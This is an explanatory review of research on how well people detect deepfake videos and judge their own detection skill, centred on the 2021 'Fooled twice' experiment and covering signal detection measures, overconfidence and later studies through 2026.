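# The "Fooled Twice" Study: How Well People Detect Deepfakes, and How Well They Think They Do

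## What was known before 2021, and how detection is measured

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to pass as genuine. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, trace the word to 2017, when a Reddit user posted altered videos under the name "deepfakes". Most early examples put celebrities' faces into jokes or pornography. People soon worried more about fraud and political forgery, which raised the question of whether ordinary viewers can spot a fake.

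Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, tested 210 people and concluded that viewers mostly cannot spot deepfakes but think they can. Other researchers had already spent several years testing people on manipulated pictures, with results ranging from chance to nearly nine in ten correct. Much of that variation comes from differences in the material and in how the researchers asked the question.

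### Face swaps and the Challenge dataset

Definitions of "deepfake" vary. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), an early legal survey of the dangers, applies the term to all realistic digital fakery in images, video and audio. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reserves it for videos in which a deep neural network has swapped one face for another. *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) favors a broad definition and notes that earlier literature sorted deepfakes into face swaps, lip-syncing and head puppetry. The 2021 experiment used face swaps. Researchers in this field only later began to study video that a model generates entirely from a prompt.

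Suppose someone has footage of Alice and wants it to show Bob. The usual software first finds the face in every frame of both people's footage, crops it and lines it up. It then trains a network in which an encoder squeezes a picture of a face into a short code and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. Alice and Bob share an encoder but have separate decoders. Because the encoder must work for both people, it learns what their faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, while Bob's decoder learns only what is particular to Bob. Running Alice's frames through the encoder and then Bob's decoder produces Bob's face in Alice's pose and lighting. The software then pastes that face into the original frame. Dolhansky and colleagues found that a mask that stops at the eyebrows can leave a second pair of eyebrows, and that blending the whole face gives an average of the two people, so they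 blended only a narrow border. In 2020, training took about a day per pair of faces on one graphics processor, and the method struggled with glasses and extreme head angles.

Their dataset came from a public competition that Facebook organised for detection software. The company paid 3,426 actors to talk on camera in everyday settings without professional lighting, and all of them agreed to have their faces manipulated. The finished set features 960 of these actors and contains 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 are fake. The competition clips were ten seconds long.

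Because each fake has an original, experimenters can show the real clip to one group of viewers and the altered one to another. The room, gestures and clothes are the same in both, so a difference in the groups' answers must come from the alteration. The label "real" is also more trustworthy than it would be for a video found online. Köbis and colleagues chose these actors because viewers don't know them. Viewers of a famous deepfake may have seen it before, or may want to believe or dismiss it because of what they think of the person shown.

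The clips show unknown actors saying dull things, and viewers have no stake in whether the actors really said them. This limits what researchers can learn about propaganda from the clips. The quality of the fakes also varies because Facebook deliberately included some crude methods to represent low-effort fakes, so a study's result depends heavily on which clips the researcher uses. Facebook also altered the voices in some clips but did not count this as a deepfake for the competition, so a clip labelled real may contain a fake voice.

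### What the early tests found

The highest score in this literature comes from a study of still photographs with no face swaps. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, ran a website that showed visitors two photographs and asked which one a neural network had altered by removing an object, such as a boat on the sea. The site revealed the answer after each guess. Among visitors who judged at least ten pairs, 78% chose correctly on the first pair and 88% on the tenth, and accuracy then levelled off. The 88% therefore describes people who had practice and feedback, and who knew that one of the two photographs was altered.

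Manipulated faces proved harder to detect. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues showed 204 people, mostly computer science students, 60 still frames each, half of them manipulated. Each frame disappeared after two, four or six seconds, and the time limit made no significant difference. Viewers classified 68.69% correctly when the frames came from uncompressed video, 66.57% with light compression and 58.73% with heavy compression. *Fooled twice* gives the 68.69% figure as the one for high-quality images, but it belongs to the uncompressed ones. In a smaller test in *FaceForensics* (2018), the forerunner to that dataset, 14 participants scored about 50% on heavily compressed images, no better than guessing. Social networks compress uploaded videos, so the lower scores on compressed images may be more realistic.

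The closest precedent for video is Korshunov and Marcel's *Deepfake detection* (2020), which also used Challenge clips. The researchers picked 60 fakes, graded them by eye into five levels of difficulty with twelve clips in each, and mixed in the 60 originals. Sixty staff and students at the Idiap research institute in Switzerland each judged 40 clips after seeing examples, and could answer "I do not know". Only 24.5% of answers to the most convincing fakes were "fake", compared with 71.1% for the fakes graded "easy". The lower figure comes from twelve clips selected for being hard, though it is widely cited as a measure of how badly people detect good deepfakes. Viewers recognised 82.2% of the originals, and over the whole set they did better than the two detection programs in the comparison.

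Another experiment, which Köbis and colleagues discuss, measured belief instead of detection. It used a BuzzFeed video in which AI makes Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump, before an actor reveals the trick. Researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or one of two clips that stopped before the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever said such a thing. About 15% and 16% of those who saw the shortened clips answered yes, against 17% of those who saw the reveal, a difference well within chance. Uncertainty was higher among those who saw the shortened clips, with 35% and 37% answering "I don't know", against 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Obama was unlikely to make such an insult in public, which may have made viewers less likely to believe it. Because every group saw some version of the deepfake, the experiment can't show how much belief or doubt the video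 itself created.

### Two predictions

These studies did not settle whether viewers would more often mistake deepfakes for real videos or real videos for deepfakes. Chesney and Citron had given a reason to expect too much suspicion. They argued that as the public learns that video can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily convince people that it is a deepfake. They called this benefit to liars the liar's dividend, and noted that it grows as people are taught about deepfakes. Köbis and colleagues used this idea to predict that, in a laboratory test, people who know about deepfakes would judge too many videos to be fake and reject real ones.

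The opposite prediction is that viewers assume a video is real until something in it looks plainly wrong, and so miss most of the good fakes. This assumption would come from habit, since nearly all the video people see is real. Dolhansky and colleagues suggested that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million videos in realistic conditions. People also tend to trust pictures and sound more than text, because they resemble direct experience.

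A laboratory test can determine which error is more common among viewers of neutral clips. It tells us less about the liar's dividend, which requires only that some people, often with a motive, doubt one particular recording. Someone could accept every clip of an unknown actor as real and still welcome an excuse to dismiss a recording of a favourite politician as fake.

### Separating skill from habit

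Researchers cannot tell which of these predictions is right from accuracy, the share of videos that a viewer classifies correctly. If half the videos are fake, a viewer who always answers "real" scores 50%, the same as someone who flips a coin scores on average. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for judgements about faint or ambiguous signals.

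Signal detection theory uses two proportions. The hit rate is the share of fake videos that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real videos that the viewer calls fake. (Computer scientists often call these the "true positive rate" and "false positive rate.") The theory assumes that every video gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, which varies in strength. The strengths for real videos follow a bell curve, and those for fakes follow a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The viewer says "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold.

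Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell fakes from real videos at all. A positive c means the viewer leans toward answering "real", and a negative c means the viewer leans toward "fake".

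Take four invented viewers who each watch ten fake and ten real videos.

| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | Accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Cleo | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Dan | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% | 0 | 0.52 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo have the same accuracy, but Ben catches three fakes and Cleo nine because Ben needs a lot of evidence before saying "fake" and Cleo needs hardly any. The two are equally good at telling real from fake, and better at it than Ana. Either would score about 65% with the threshold at the midpoint. Ben and Dan catch the same number of fakes, and only the false alarms show that Dan is guessing. The liar's-dividend prediction is that most viewers resemble Cleo, with c below zero, and the seeing-is-believing prediction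 is that they resemble Ben.

In the user study reported in *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020), 61 people, mostly computer scientists, called 15.0% of real videos fake. They caught 85.7% of fakes made with an older method but only 34.2% of those made with a newer, high-quality one. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the older fakes and 0.6 for the newer ones, so the better forgeries were harder to tell from real videos. The 34.2% still understates viewers' ability to tell them apart, because a viewer with the same d′ and no bias toward either answer would catch about 62% of the newer fakes, though with many more false alarms. The 24.5% detection rate in Korshunov and Marcel is also affected by bias. Those viewers called at most 17.8% of the originals fake, which implies a little sensitivity and a strong reluctance to say "fake", rather than worse-than-chance detection.

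Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of the test set that is fake. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) lists a 2017 test in which 42 people judged 30 face photographs and got 55.62% right. Guessing at random would have scored about 50%, but calling every photograph manipulated would have scored 77%, because 23 of the 30 were.

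Scores also depend on the form of the question. Choosing the fake from a pair, as visitors to the website of Groh and colleagues did, is easier than judging one item alone, because the viewer can compare the two. By the standard formulas, an unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% right on single items and about 76% on pairs. Part of the gap between the 88% for photographs and the lower scores for faces therefore comes from this difference in format.

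### Three kinds of overconfidence

The second failing in the title *Fooled twice* is people's mistaken view of their own skill. Psychologists had used "overconfidence" to mean several things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student who got three quiz answers right believes it was five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student expects the top score and half the class does better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, people may give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, but such ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

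Deepfake studies mostly measure confidence in two ways. Per-video confidence is the viewer's stated probability of having judged one video correctly, from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. The estimated score is the number of videos in the whole test that the viewer believes they got right or will get right. Moore and Healy object to the first method because being too sure of a single answer is both overestimation and overprecision, so the method mixes the two. They recommend asking about a whole set of items, which reduces the confusion. The per-video scale also starts at 50%, so someone who is purely guessing can overstate their chance of being right but can't understate it.

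They also found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but tend to rank themselves below others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. They explain this without assuming that people are vain. Suppose a viewer expects to get 14 of 20 videos right, actually gets 11, and has a vague but accurate feeling of having got about 11. Knowing that this feeling is unreliable, the viewer sensibly guesses 12 or 13, between the expected and actual scores, and so overestimates. A sufficiently hard deepfake test should therefore produce some overestimation in almost any group that expected it to be easier.

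In earlier experiments on telling AI-written text from human writing, people overestimated their ability unless they were paid for accurate estimates. Köbis and colleagues thought video might be different, because people take in moving images more easily than text and may trust their judgement of them more. Before collecting any data, they registered a prediction that people would be overconfident, and planned to pay for accurate estimates.

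## The 2021 experiment and what it showed

### Design

Köbis and colleagues recruited 210 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. About 84% of them were British, and their average age was 35. Each received £2.50 for a session of about 19 minutes.

The test used 16 scenes from the Challenge dataset, each about ten seconds long and available in a real and a face-swapped version. The researchers drew them at random from a pool of the 3,000 clips that were hardest for AI classifiers. The pool came from MIT Media Lab's *Detect DeepFakes* project, whose website lets visitors test themselves on such videos. Each participant saw eight scenes in the real version and the other eight in the fake one. A second set of clips reversed the versions, so roughly half the participants judged each version of a scene.

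Before the test, the researchers told participants that each clip had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could continue. They could replay a clip as often as they liked. They then said whether it was a deepfake, rated their confidence on a slider from 50 to 100, and answered a simple question about what the clip showed. They got 94.2% of these content questions right, so they were evidently watching. They learned their results only at the end.

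The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 74 people in the control group just took the test. The 64 in the awareness group first read a text by Chesney and Citron about the harm deepfakes can do and had to answer a question about it. The 72 in the payment group could earn an extra £3. At the end, the software picked one of the 16 clips at random, and the participant received the bonus if they had judged that clip correctly.

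After the last clip, all participants estimated how many clips they had judged correctly, and earned £0.50 if they came within one of the true number. The researchers didn't tell them about this reward until then. Someone who knew about it earlier could have flipped a coin for every clip, estimated eight, and had a better than even chance of earning the reward.

### Accuracy

Participants classified 57.6% of the clips correctly, or 9.2 out of 16. With 210 people, guessing would almost never produce a result that far above 50%. Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.484, which is low. A viewer with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would get 59.6% right.

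Participants did significantly better than chance on only five of the 16 scenes, getting 58% to 78% right. On the other eleven, they got 47% to 56% right. About 210 people judged each scene, so accuracy had to reach roughly 57% to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a slight ability to detect deepfakes in any one scene, but participants' combined accuracy on those eleven scenes was below 52%.

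For four scenes, 62% to 75% of viewers identified the fake version as fake, and only 19% of viewers called the real versions fake. For the other twelve, viewers called the fake versions fake 31% of the time and the real versions fake 27% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for the four scenes and 0.1 for the twelve. Grouping the four scenes after the fact because their fakes were detected best exaggerates the difference a little, but with about 100 viewers per version, it cannot explain most of it.

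Glasses may be part of the explanation. Four people who did not know the study's purpose coded the features of every clip, and Köbis and colleagues report in the supplement that accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher when the person on screen wore glasses. This fits with the face-swap software's trouble with glasses. With only 16 scenes, though, two or three unusual clips could produce the same result.

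The title's claim that "People cannot detect deepfakes" is too strong as a statement about the average, since participants did beat chance. The paper's text makes the more careful claim that people cannot do so "reliably". The title is close to the truth for 12 of the 16 fakes. The 57.6% average combines a few fakes that most people recognized with many that almost nobody could tell from the original. A different mix of clips would have given a different number, and these came from a pool selected to be difficult for software, not for people.

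### The leaning toward "real"

Participants answered "real" 67.4% of the time, despite knowing that each clip was as likely to be fake as real. Average response bias (c) was 0.518, well above zero. Fourteen people called all 16 clips real. If each clip has a 50% chance of being fake, the chance that all 16 are real is 1 in 65,536.

The supplement gives an overall hit rate of 40.2% and a false-alarm rate of 24.9%. From these one can reconstruct the average viewer. Of eight fakes, this viewer catches 3.2 and accepts 4.8 as real. Of eight real clips, the viewer accepts 6.0 and wrongly rejects 2.0. That makes 9.2 correct answers in all. (Putting the two rates into the formulas for d′ and c gives 0.43 and 0.46, slightly below the published values. The published values are averages of each participant's own d′ and c, and pooling people with different thresholds blurs the measurement.)

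Removing the bias would raise accuracy by only about two points, to the 59.6% mentioned above. The bias had a much larger effect on the kind of mistake people made. An unbiased viewer with the same sensitivity would catch 4.8 of the eight fakes instead of 3.2, but would also reject 3.2 of the eight real clips instead of 2.0.

This result contradicts the prediction that people who know about deepfakes become too suspicious of real video. Even the awareness group, who had just read a warning by the two scholars who coined "liar's dividend", called 10.4 of the 16 clips real, not significantly fewer than the control group's 11.0. But Köbis and colleagues had excluded political clips, so no participant had a motive to dismiss a video as fake.

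### Warnings and payment

Neither the warning nor the money improved detection.

| Group | People | Correct out of 16 | d′ | c | Motivation (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 74 | 9.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 6.19 |
| Awareness text | 64 | 9.34 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 6.09 |
| £3 bonus | 72 | 9.24 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 6.25 |

Köbis and colleagues conclude that people fail to spot deepfakes because they can't, not because they don't try. The researchers included the text and the bonus to make people try harder, but the control group already rated its motivation above 6 out of 7, and neither treatment raised it (last column of the table). The experiment therefore shows that motivated people do badly, but not how much worse unmotivated people would do, or whether a warning would help someone scrolling through a feed without thinking about deepfakes. The researchers acknowledge that motivation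 was already near its ceiling and suggest this may be because Prolific participants are unusually conscientious.

The bonus was also small. It depended on a single clip, so someone who raised their accuracy by ten percentage points could expect to earn only 30 pence more. The awareness text described the dangers of deepfakes but did not explain how to recognise one.

The sample was also too small to rule out a modest gain. According to the supplement, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups of f = 0.216, where f compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of individual scores. Here, that is a difference of about one clip out of 16, or six percentage points, between the best group and the worst. The estimated gains were 1.5 points for the text and 0.8 for the bonus, each with a standard error of about two points, so the data are compatible with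 a true gain of four or five points, which would be useful for people who beat chance by less than eight.

Extra effort during the test did not seem to help much either. Participants who replayed clips more often were less confident but not significantly more accurate, and accuracy did not rise over the 16 rounds. Each additional point of self-rated motivation was associated with 3.2 points more confidence but only 1.4 points more accuracy, and the increase in accuracy was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

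### Two measures of confidence

The paper treats its two measures of confidence as agreeing that people overrate themselves. They agree on the direction but differ greatly in size.

Participants' confidence in their answer for each video averaged about 78%, some 20 points above their accuracy. Average confidence varied little between scenes, from 74% to 83%, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. Confidence roughly matched accuracy on only three scenes, all among the easiest.

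Some of this gap may come from the slider, which ran from 50 to 100. The average response for every scene was close to the midpoint of 75, and some people may have left the slider near the middle to mean "fairly sure" rather than a 75% probability.

Participants seemed less overconfident when they estimated their total score. On average, they believed they had judged about 9.9 clips correctly, when the true figure was 9.2. Their stated confidence of 78%, taken literally, would have implied more than 12 correct answers. The difference between estimated and actual scores is statistically significant (t = 2.62), but it equals only about 0.18 of the standard deviation of individual errors. The chart of individual results shows that 106 people overestimated their score, 22 got it exactly right and 82 underestimated it.

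Psychologists had seen this discrepancy long before deepfakes. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked 80 students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. On 50 typical quiz questions, the students' confidence in each answer averaged 66.7%, but they got 52.9% right. Yet their estimates of how many they had right were, on average, only about one too low. The researchers argue that people draw on different experience for the two judgments. To judge a single answer, they use clues that usually work, such as that a city with a top football team is probably the larger of two. To estimate a total, they think of how such quizzes normally turn out, and quiz-setters like tricky questions. When the researchers instead used a random sample of pairs of German cities, the overconfidence in single answers disappeared, and the students underestimated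 their totals by about nine in 50.

The deepfake clips resemble the tricky quiz, since they came from a pool selected for difficulty. Visual clues that work well on ordinary video may have misled people here, which would inflate their confidence on each video even if they don't generally overrate themselves. The comparison isn't perfect, because few participants in 2021 can have taken enough deepfake tests to know how they usually do. Köbis and colleagues also paid for accurate estimates of the total but not for accurate confidence ratings, so either the form of the question or the money could explain why the gap was smaller for totals. In the earlier research on AI-written text, payment had removed overconfidence. The result for video is closer to that than the phrase "but think they can" suggests.

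### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

Köbis and colleagues also report that the lowest scorers were the most overconfident, with a correlation of −0.475 between overconfidence and score. They link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. The usual explanation is that judging one's own performance takes the same skill as doing the task, so people without that skill don't realize they lack it.

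But much of a correlation like this follows from arithmetic. Overconfidence here means the estimated score minus the actual score, so the actual score appears on both sides of the comparison, once with a minus sign. Suppose every viewer estimates that they got ten right. Someone who got seven right has overestimated by three, and someone who got twelve right has underestimated by two. Low scorers look overconfident and high scorers look underconfident, although none has more insight into their own performance than another.

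The published figures allow a check on how much of the −0.475 arises this way. Actual scores had a standard deviation of 1.86 clips, and the estimates must have had one of about 3.2. If the estimates had no connection with the scores at all, the correlation would be

−1.86 / √(1.86² + 3.2²) ≈ −0.50

The observed value is almost the same, and it implies a correlation of only about 0.04 between people's estimated and actual scores. This suggests that hardly anyone had any idea how they had done, so the data don't show that poor detectors were less aware of their performance than good ones.

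Luck makes the problem worse, because on a test of 16 hard clips, even people of identical skill would get scores that differ by nearly as much as these did. Many of the "low performers" were probably average viewers who were unlucky in their guesses, and they would not have known that those guesses were wrong.

A fairer test measures skill on one set of questions and self-assessment on another. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) did this with 151 people and a series of visual logic puzzles. Weak performers were appropriately less confident than strong ones, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from the performance scores, not from poor self-knowledge.

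The limits of a scale can also produce the pattern. Krajč and Ortmann (2007), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, point out that people in the lowest category can only place themselves too high, and people in the highest can only place themselves too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reproduced the pattern in 665 students' predictions of their exam grades with a model that included only random error and the scale's limits. Köbis and colleagues concede that the effect is often "partially mechanical" because poor performers have more room for overconfidence. In their experiment, the subtraction probably mattered more than the scale's limits, since few participants scored near either end.

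### Why people answered "real"

The researchers conclude that viewers follow the "seeing is believing" rule and accept a video unless something looks wrong. The confidence ratings fit this account. When participants answered "real", they were 79.8% confident if they were right and 79.2% confident if they were wrong. When they answered "fake", the figures were 75.7% and 70.6%. This pattern would be expected if "fake" means that a viewer noticed something, which may be more or less convincing, while "real" means only that nothing stood out. Participants were also more confident in their "real" answers, although these were less often correct. Based on the overall hit and false-alarm rates, about 56% of "real" answers were right, compared with 62% of "fake" ones.

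Köbis and colleagues discuss another possible explanation. Participants may have been used to seeing hardly any fakes in everyday life and carried that expectation into a test where half the videos were fake. The researchers reply that participants had to show they knew the 50% figure before they could start, and infer that the bias was probably not deliberate. That rules out a misunderstanding of the instructions, but participants could still have answered out of habit. The confidence ratings don't rule this out either, since someone who expects most videos to be real would also feel surer when answering "real".

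The two accounts may describe the same habit, since people presumably learned to trust video by watching authentic video. Köbis and colleagues did not vary the share of fakes or tell viewers after each clip whether they were right. An experiment that did either could start to separate the two accounts by measuring how quickly the leaning fades.

The quality of the fakes also affects how biased viewers appear to be. As fakes improve, the midpoint from which c is measured moves closer to the real videos, so a viewer who always needs the same amount of visible evidence before calling a video fake will get a higher c on better fakes. In this experiment, c was about 0.2 for the four scenes whose fakes most people caught and about 0.55 for the other twelve. Part of the bias toward "real" therefore reflects how good these particular face swaps were, which may help explain why some later experiments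 with other videos don't find it.

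## Later tests of accuracy, bias and overconfidence

### The closest test to a repeat

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed the literature up to December 2023 in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and mentioned no exact repetition of the 2021 test. Somoray and Miller's 2022 experiment comes closest. They recruited 454 unpaid volunteers through social media, most of them in Australia. Each volunteer judged 20 ten-second clips from the Challenge dataset, ten real and ten face-swapped. As in 2021, people had to show that they knew half the clips were fake before they could start. None of the actors wore glasses, and the fakes matched the harder grades in Korshunov and Marcel's scheme.

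The volunteers classified 60.7% of clips correctly, slightly more than the 57.6% in 2021. Somoray and Miller had predicted a bias toward answering "real", but the volunteers gave that answer only 51% of the time.

These figures imply a hit rate of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 38%, compared with 40% and 25% in 2021. That gives a d′ of 0.54, against 0.43 from the pooled 2021 rates. The volunteers were only a little better than the 2021 participants at telling fakes from real clips. The main difference is that they needed less evidence before answering "fake". The quality of the fakes can't explain much of this, because the two sets were about equally hard to tell from the originals.

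Somoray and Miller suggest that their volunteers were more motivated and so relied less on the "seeing is believing" shortcut. The 2021 data give this little support, because those participants were already highly motivated and the bonus barely changed their bias. Somoray and Miller also cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people who found the website on their own scored 69% and Prolific recruits scored 66%, but that difference concerns accuracy, not bias. It is more likely, though still a guess, that people who respond to an advertisement for a deepfake study are already thinking about fakes. Some of them posted detection tips in the comments under the advertisements.

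The volunteers were overconfident on one measure and underconfident on the other. Their confidence in their judgement of each video averaged 74%, well above their accuracy. But when asked afterwards how many of the 20 clips they had judged correctly, they said about ten, the number expected from guessing, when the true figure was twelve. The 2021 experiment had left open whether paying people for accurate estimates caused a similar gap. Somoray and Miller offered no such payment and got an even more modest estimate, which suggests that the form of the question is enough to produce the gap. They propose that people trust their impression of the clip in front of them, but think about the odds when they estimate a total.

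The experiment's main purpose was to test written advice. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth or too wrinkled and whether facial hair looks natural. They scored 61%, and the others scored 60%. The data are compatible with a true gain of up to about four percentage points, and the tips in the comments may have helped some of the comparison group. The advice did not raise confidence.

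### Celebrities, sound and feedback

Participants in both experiments learned their results only at the end. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues instead revealed the answer after every clip. They paid 110 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, $10 each to judge 40 celebrity clips with sound. Half the clips were fake, with an altered face, an altered voice or both. The workers then judged the same 40 clips again in a new order.

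Accuracy rose from 63.3% in the first round to 68.0% in the second. Hashmi and colleagues treat this as learning, but the workers may have remembered some of the answers.

The workers again leaned toward "real", giving that answer 59% of the time even though they knew that half the clips were fake and saw the correct label 80 times. That corresponds to a c of about 0.25, half the 2021 value. In the second round they improved mainly on the fakes, so the bias probably weakened with feedback, which would fit a habit of assuming that video is real. Memory of particular clips could have had the same effect.

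Hashmi and colleagues also report overconfidence, because the workers' average confidence was 77.6% and their accuracy was 65.6%. But they asked the workers only once, after all 80 judgments, how confident they were in their answers. Someone can feel "78% confident" in that general sense without believing that they got 78% right. Half the workers had read a warning that listed signs such as odd shadows and mismatched lips, but, as in the Australian experiment, the advice had no significant effect on accuracy.

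### Averages across many studies

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in all.

| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
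| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

The average for video is almost identical to the 2021 result. Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people do not perform significantly above chance. Participants in individual experiments can still do better than guessing, as those in 2021 and 2022 clearly did. With so many participants, the intervals are probably wide because the tests and their results differ so much. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 51 experiments on still pictures of faces. Their average was 56.1%, which is nearly the same as the overall figure above but significantly better than chance.

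Both analyses contain signs that people lean toward answering "real". Stockner and colleagues found that people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Diel and colleagues calculated from a second set of results that people had only a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. If that figure covers only fakes, this bias would explain why it is so far below the overall accuracy.

Diel and colleagues also found that assistance, such as training with feedback or support from AI, can help people detect deepfakes. Accuracy averaged 65.1% across the 15 results that involved assistance, with an interval of 55.2% to 74.5%.

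Somoray and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the 40 studies in their review measured different things. Some studies asked for a verdict of real or fake, some also allowed "I don't know", and others used a seven-point scale of believability. One study counted a correct answer given with 82% confidence as 0.82 of a point. Among studies that asked directly for a verdict, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. The lowest figure comes from the 2021 experiment, and the highest from a test of still images in which people compared a real face with a manipulated one, an easier task than judging a single video.

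### Video generated entirely by AI

A face-swap video is mostly real footage, so the viewer has to notice a flaw in one part of it. A wholly AI-generated video has no original footage, so a mistake could appear anywhere, including in the background or the movement of objects.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 that AI had generated or extended, all without sound. Participants did not know how many were fake. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it varied with the method used to make the clips. Viewers recognized 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a text prompt and 49% of the "outpainted" clips, in which AI adds surroundings beyond the edges of a real video. There were only six clips per method, and each method used different software, so the experiment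 can't show whether the method or the software made the difference.

Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of real clips AI-generated and missed about 43% of the AI clips, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time. Overall, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers were biased toward assuming videos were synthetic. The suspicion was confined to certain subjects, such as natural scenery, where viewers took real footage for AI about half the time.

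A blog post by the company OutThink, *how to tell if a video is ai generated*, cites research in *Communications of the ACM* in which people were about 51% accurate on AI-generated media, and those who said they were familiar with deepfakes did no better.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and measured all three kinds of overconfidence. In November 2025 they tested 973 American adults on silent clips of everyday scenes, such as someone preparing food or a storm seen through a windshield. They made the fakes with Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora 2, and matched each with human-made footage of the same subject. Each participant saw nine AI clips and nine human-made ones. Each clip lasted five to nine seconds.

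Participants classified 62.5% of clips correctly, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66. They showed no overall bias, with a response criterion (c) of 0.02 and nearly equal accuracy on human-made clips (63.5%) and AI clips (61.5%).

Average overconfidence had also nearly disappeared. Before the test, participants predicted that they would get 61.9% right, which was almost exactly what they achieved. Their certainty about each clip averaged 63.7%, and the 1.2-point difference from their accuracy was not statistically significant. However, when asked to rank themselves among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 12.8 places too high on average. This comparison is slightly unfair, because Xue and colleagues calculated the true ranks within their own online sample. If people who take online studies are better at detecting deepfakes than the average adult, some of that confidence was justified.

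Individual results varied widely around the averages. The weakest quarter got 45% right but had predicted 59%, while the strongest quarter got 82% right and had predicted only 64%. Xue and colleagues note that this fits the Dunning–Kruger effect, but luck can account for much of it. On an 18-clip test, the scores of equally skilled people would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 13.7. By that rough calculation, about 70% of the variance in scores was luck. The weakest quarter's true ability would then be nearer 57%, close to what they had predicted, and the strongest quarter's nearer 68%. Even so, good and bad detectors made similar predictions, so most people can't have had much insight into their own skill.

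Xue and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to share each clip with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.4. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.33 points higher, after adjustment for the other two kinds of overconfidence and for traits such as age and use of AI tools. Neither overestimation nor overplacement was significantly linked to sharing after the same adjustment. Participants with higher overprecision were more willing to share clips they thought were human-made, but less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated.

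This is a correlation, and judging each clip's origin just before the sharing question may have influenced participants' answers. Xue and colleagues calculated overprecision by subtracting correctness from certainty, so the link may come from certainty itself, whether or not it was justified.

### Altered footage in 2026

Researchers have continued to test altered footage of real people. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 four clips each of public figures speaking. Participants got 76% right, the highest accuracy among these video experiments. Hearing the voice and knowing about the person may have helped them. The fakes may also have been easier to spot, because Chen and Goh collected the clips from public sources such as YouTube. Accuracy was 79% on real clips and 72% on deepfakes, so participants leaned slightly toward answering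 "real".

Chen and Goh found that participants were equally confident about deepfakes and real clips, but that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was larger for deepfakes (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for real clips (0.24). These numbers don't show the direction of the mismatch, so they aren't evidence of overconfidence. They also come from only two clips of each kind per person. Even someone who is always 80% sure and is right 80% of the time would show an average mismatch of about 0.26 on two clips.

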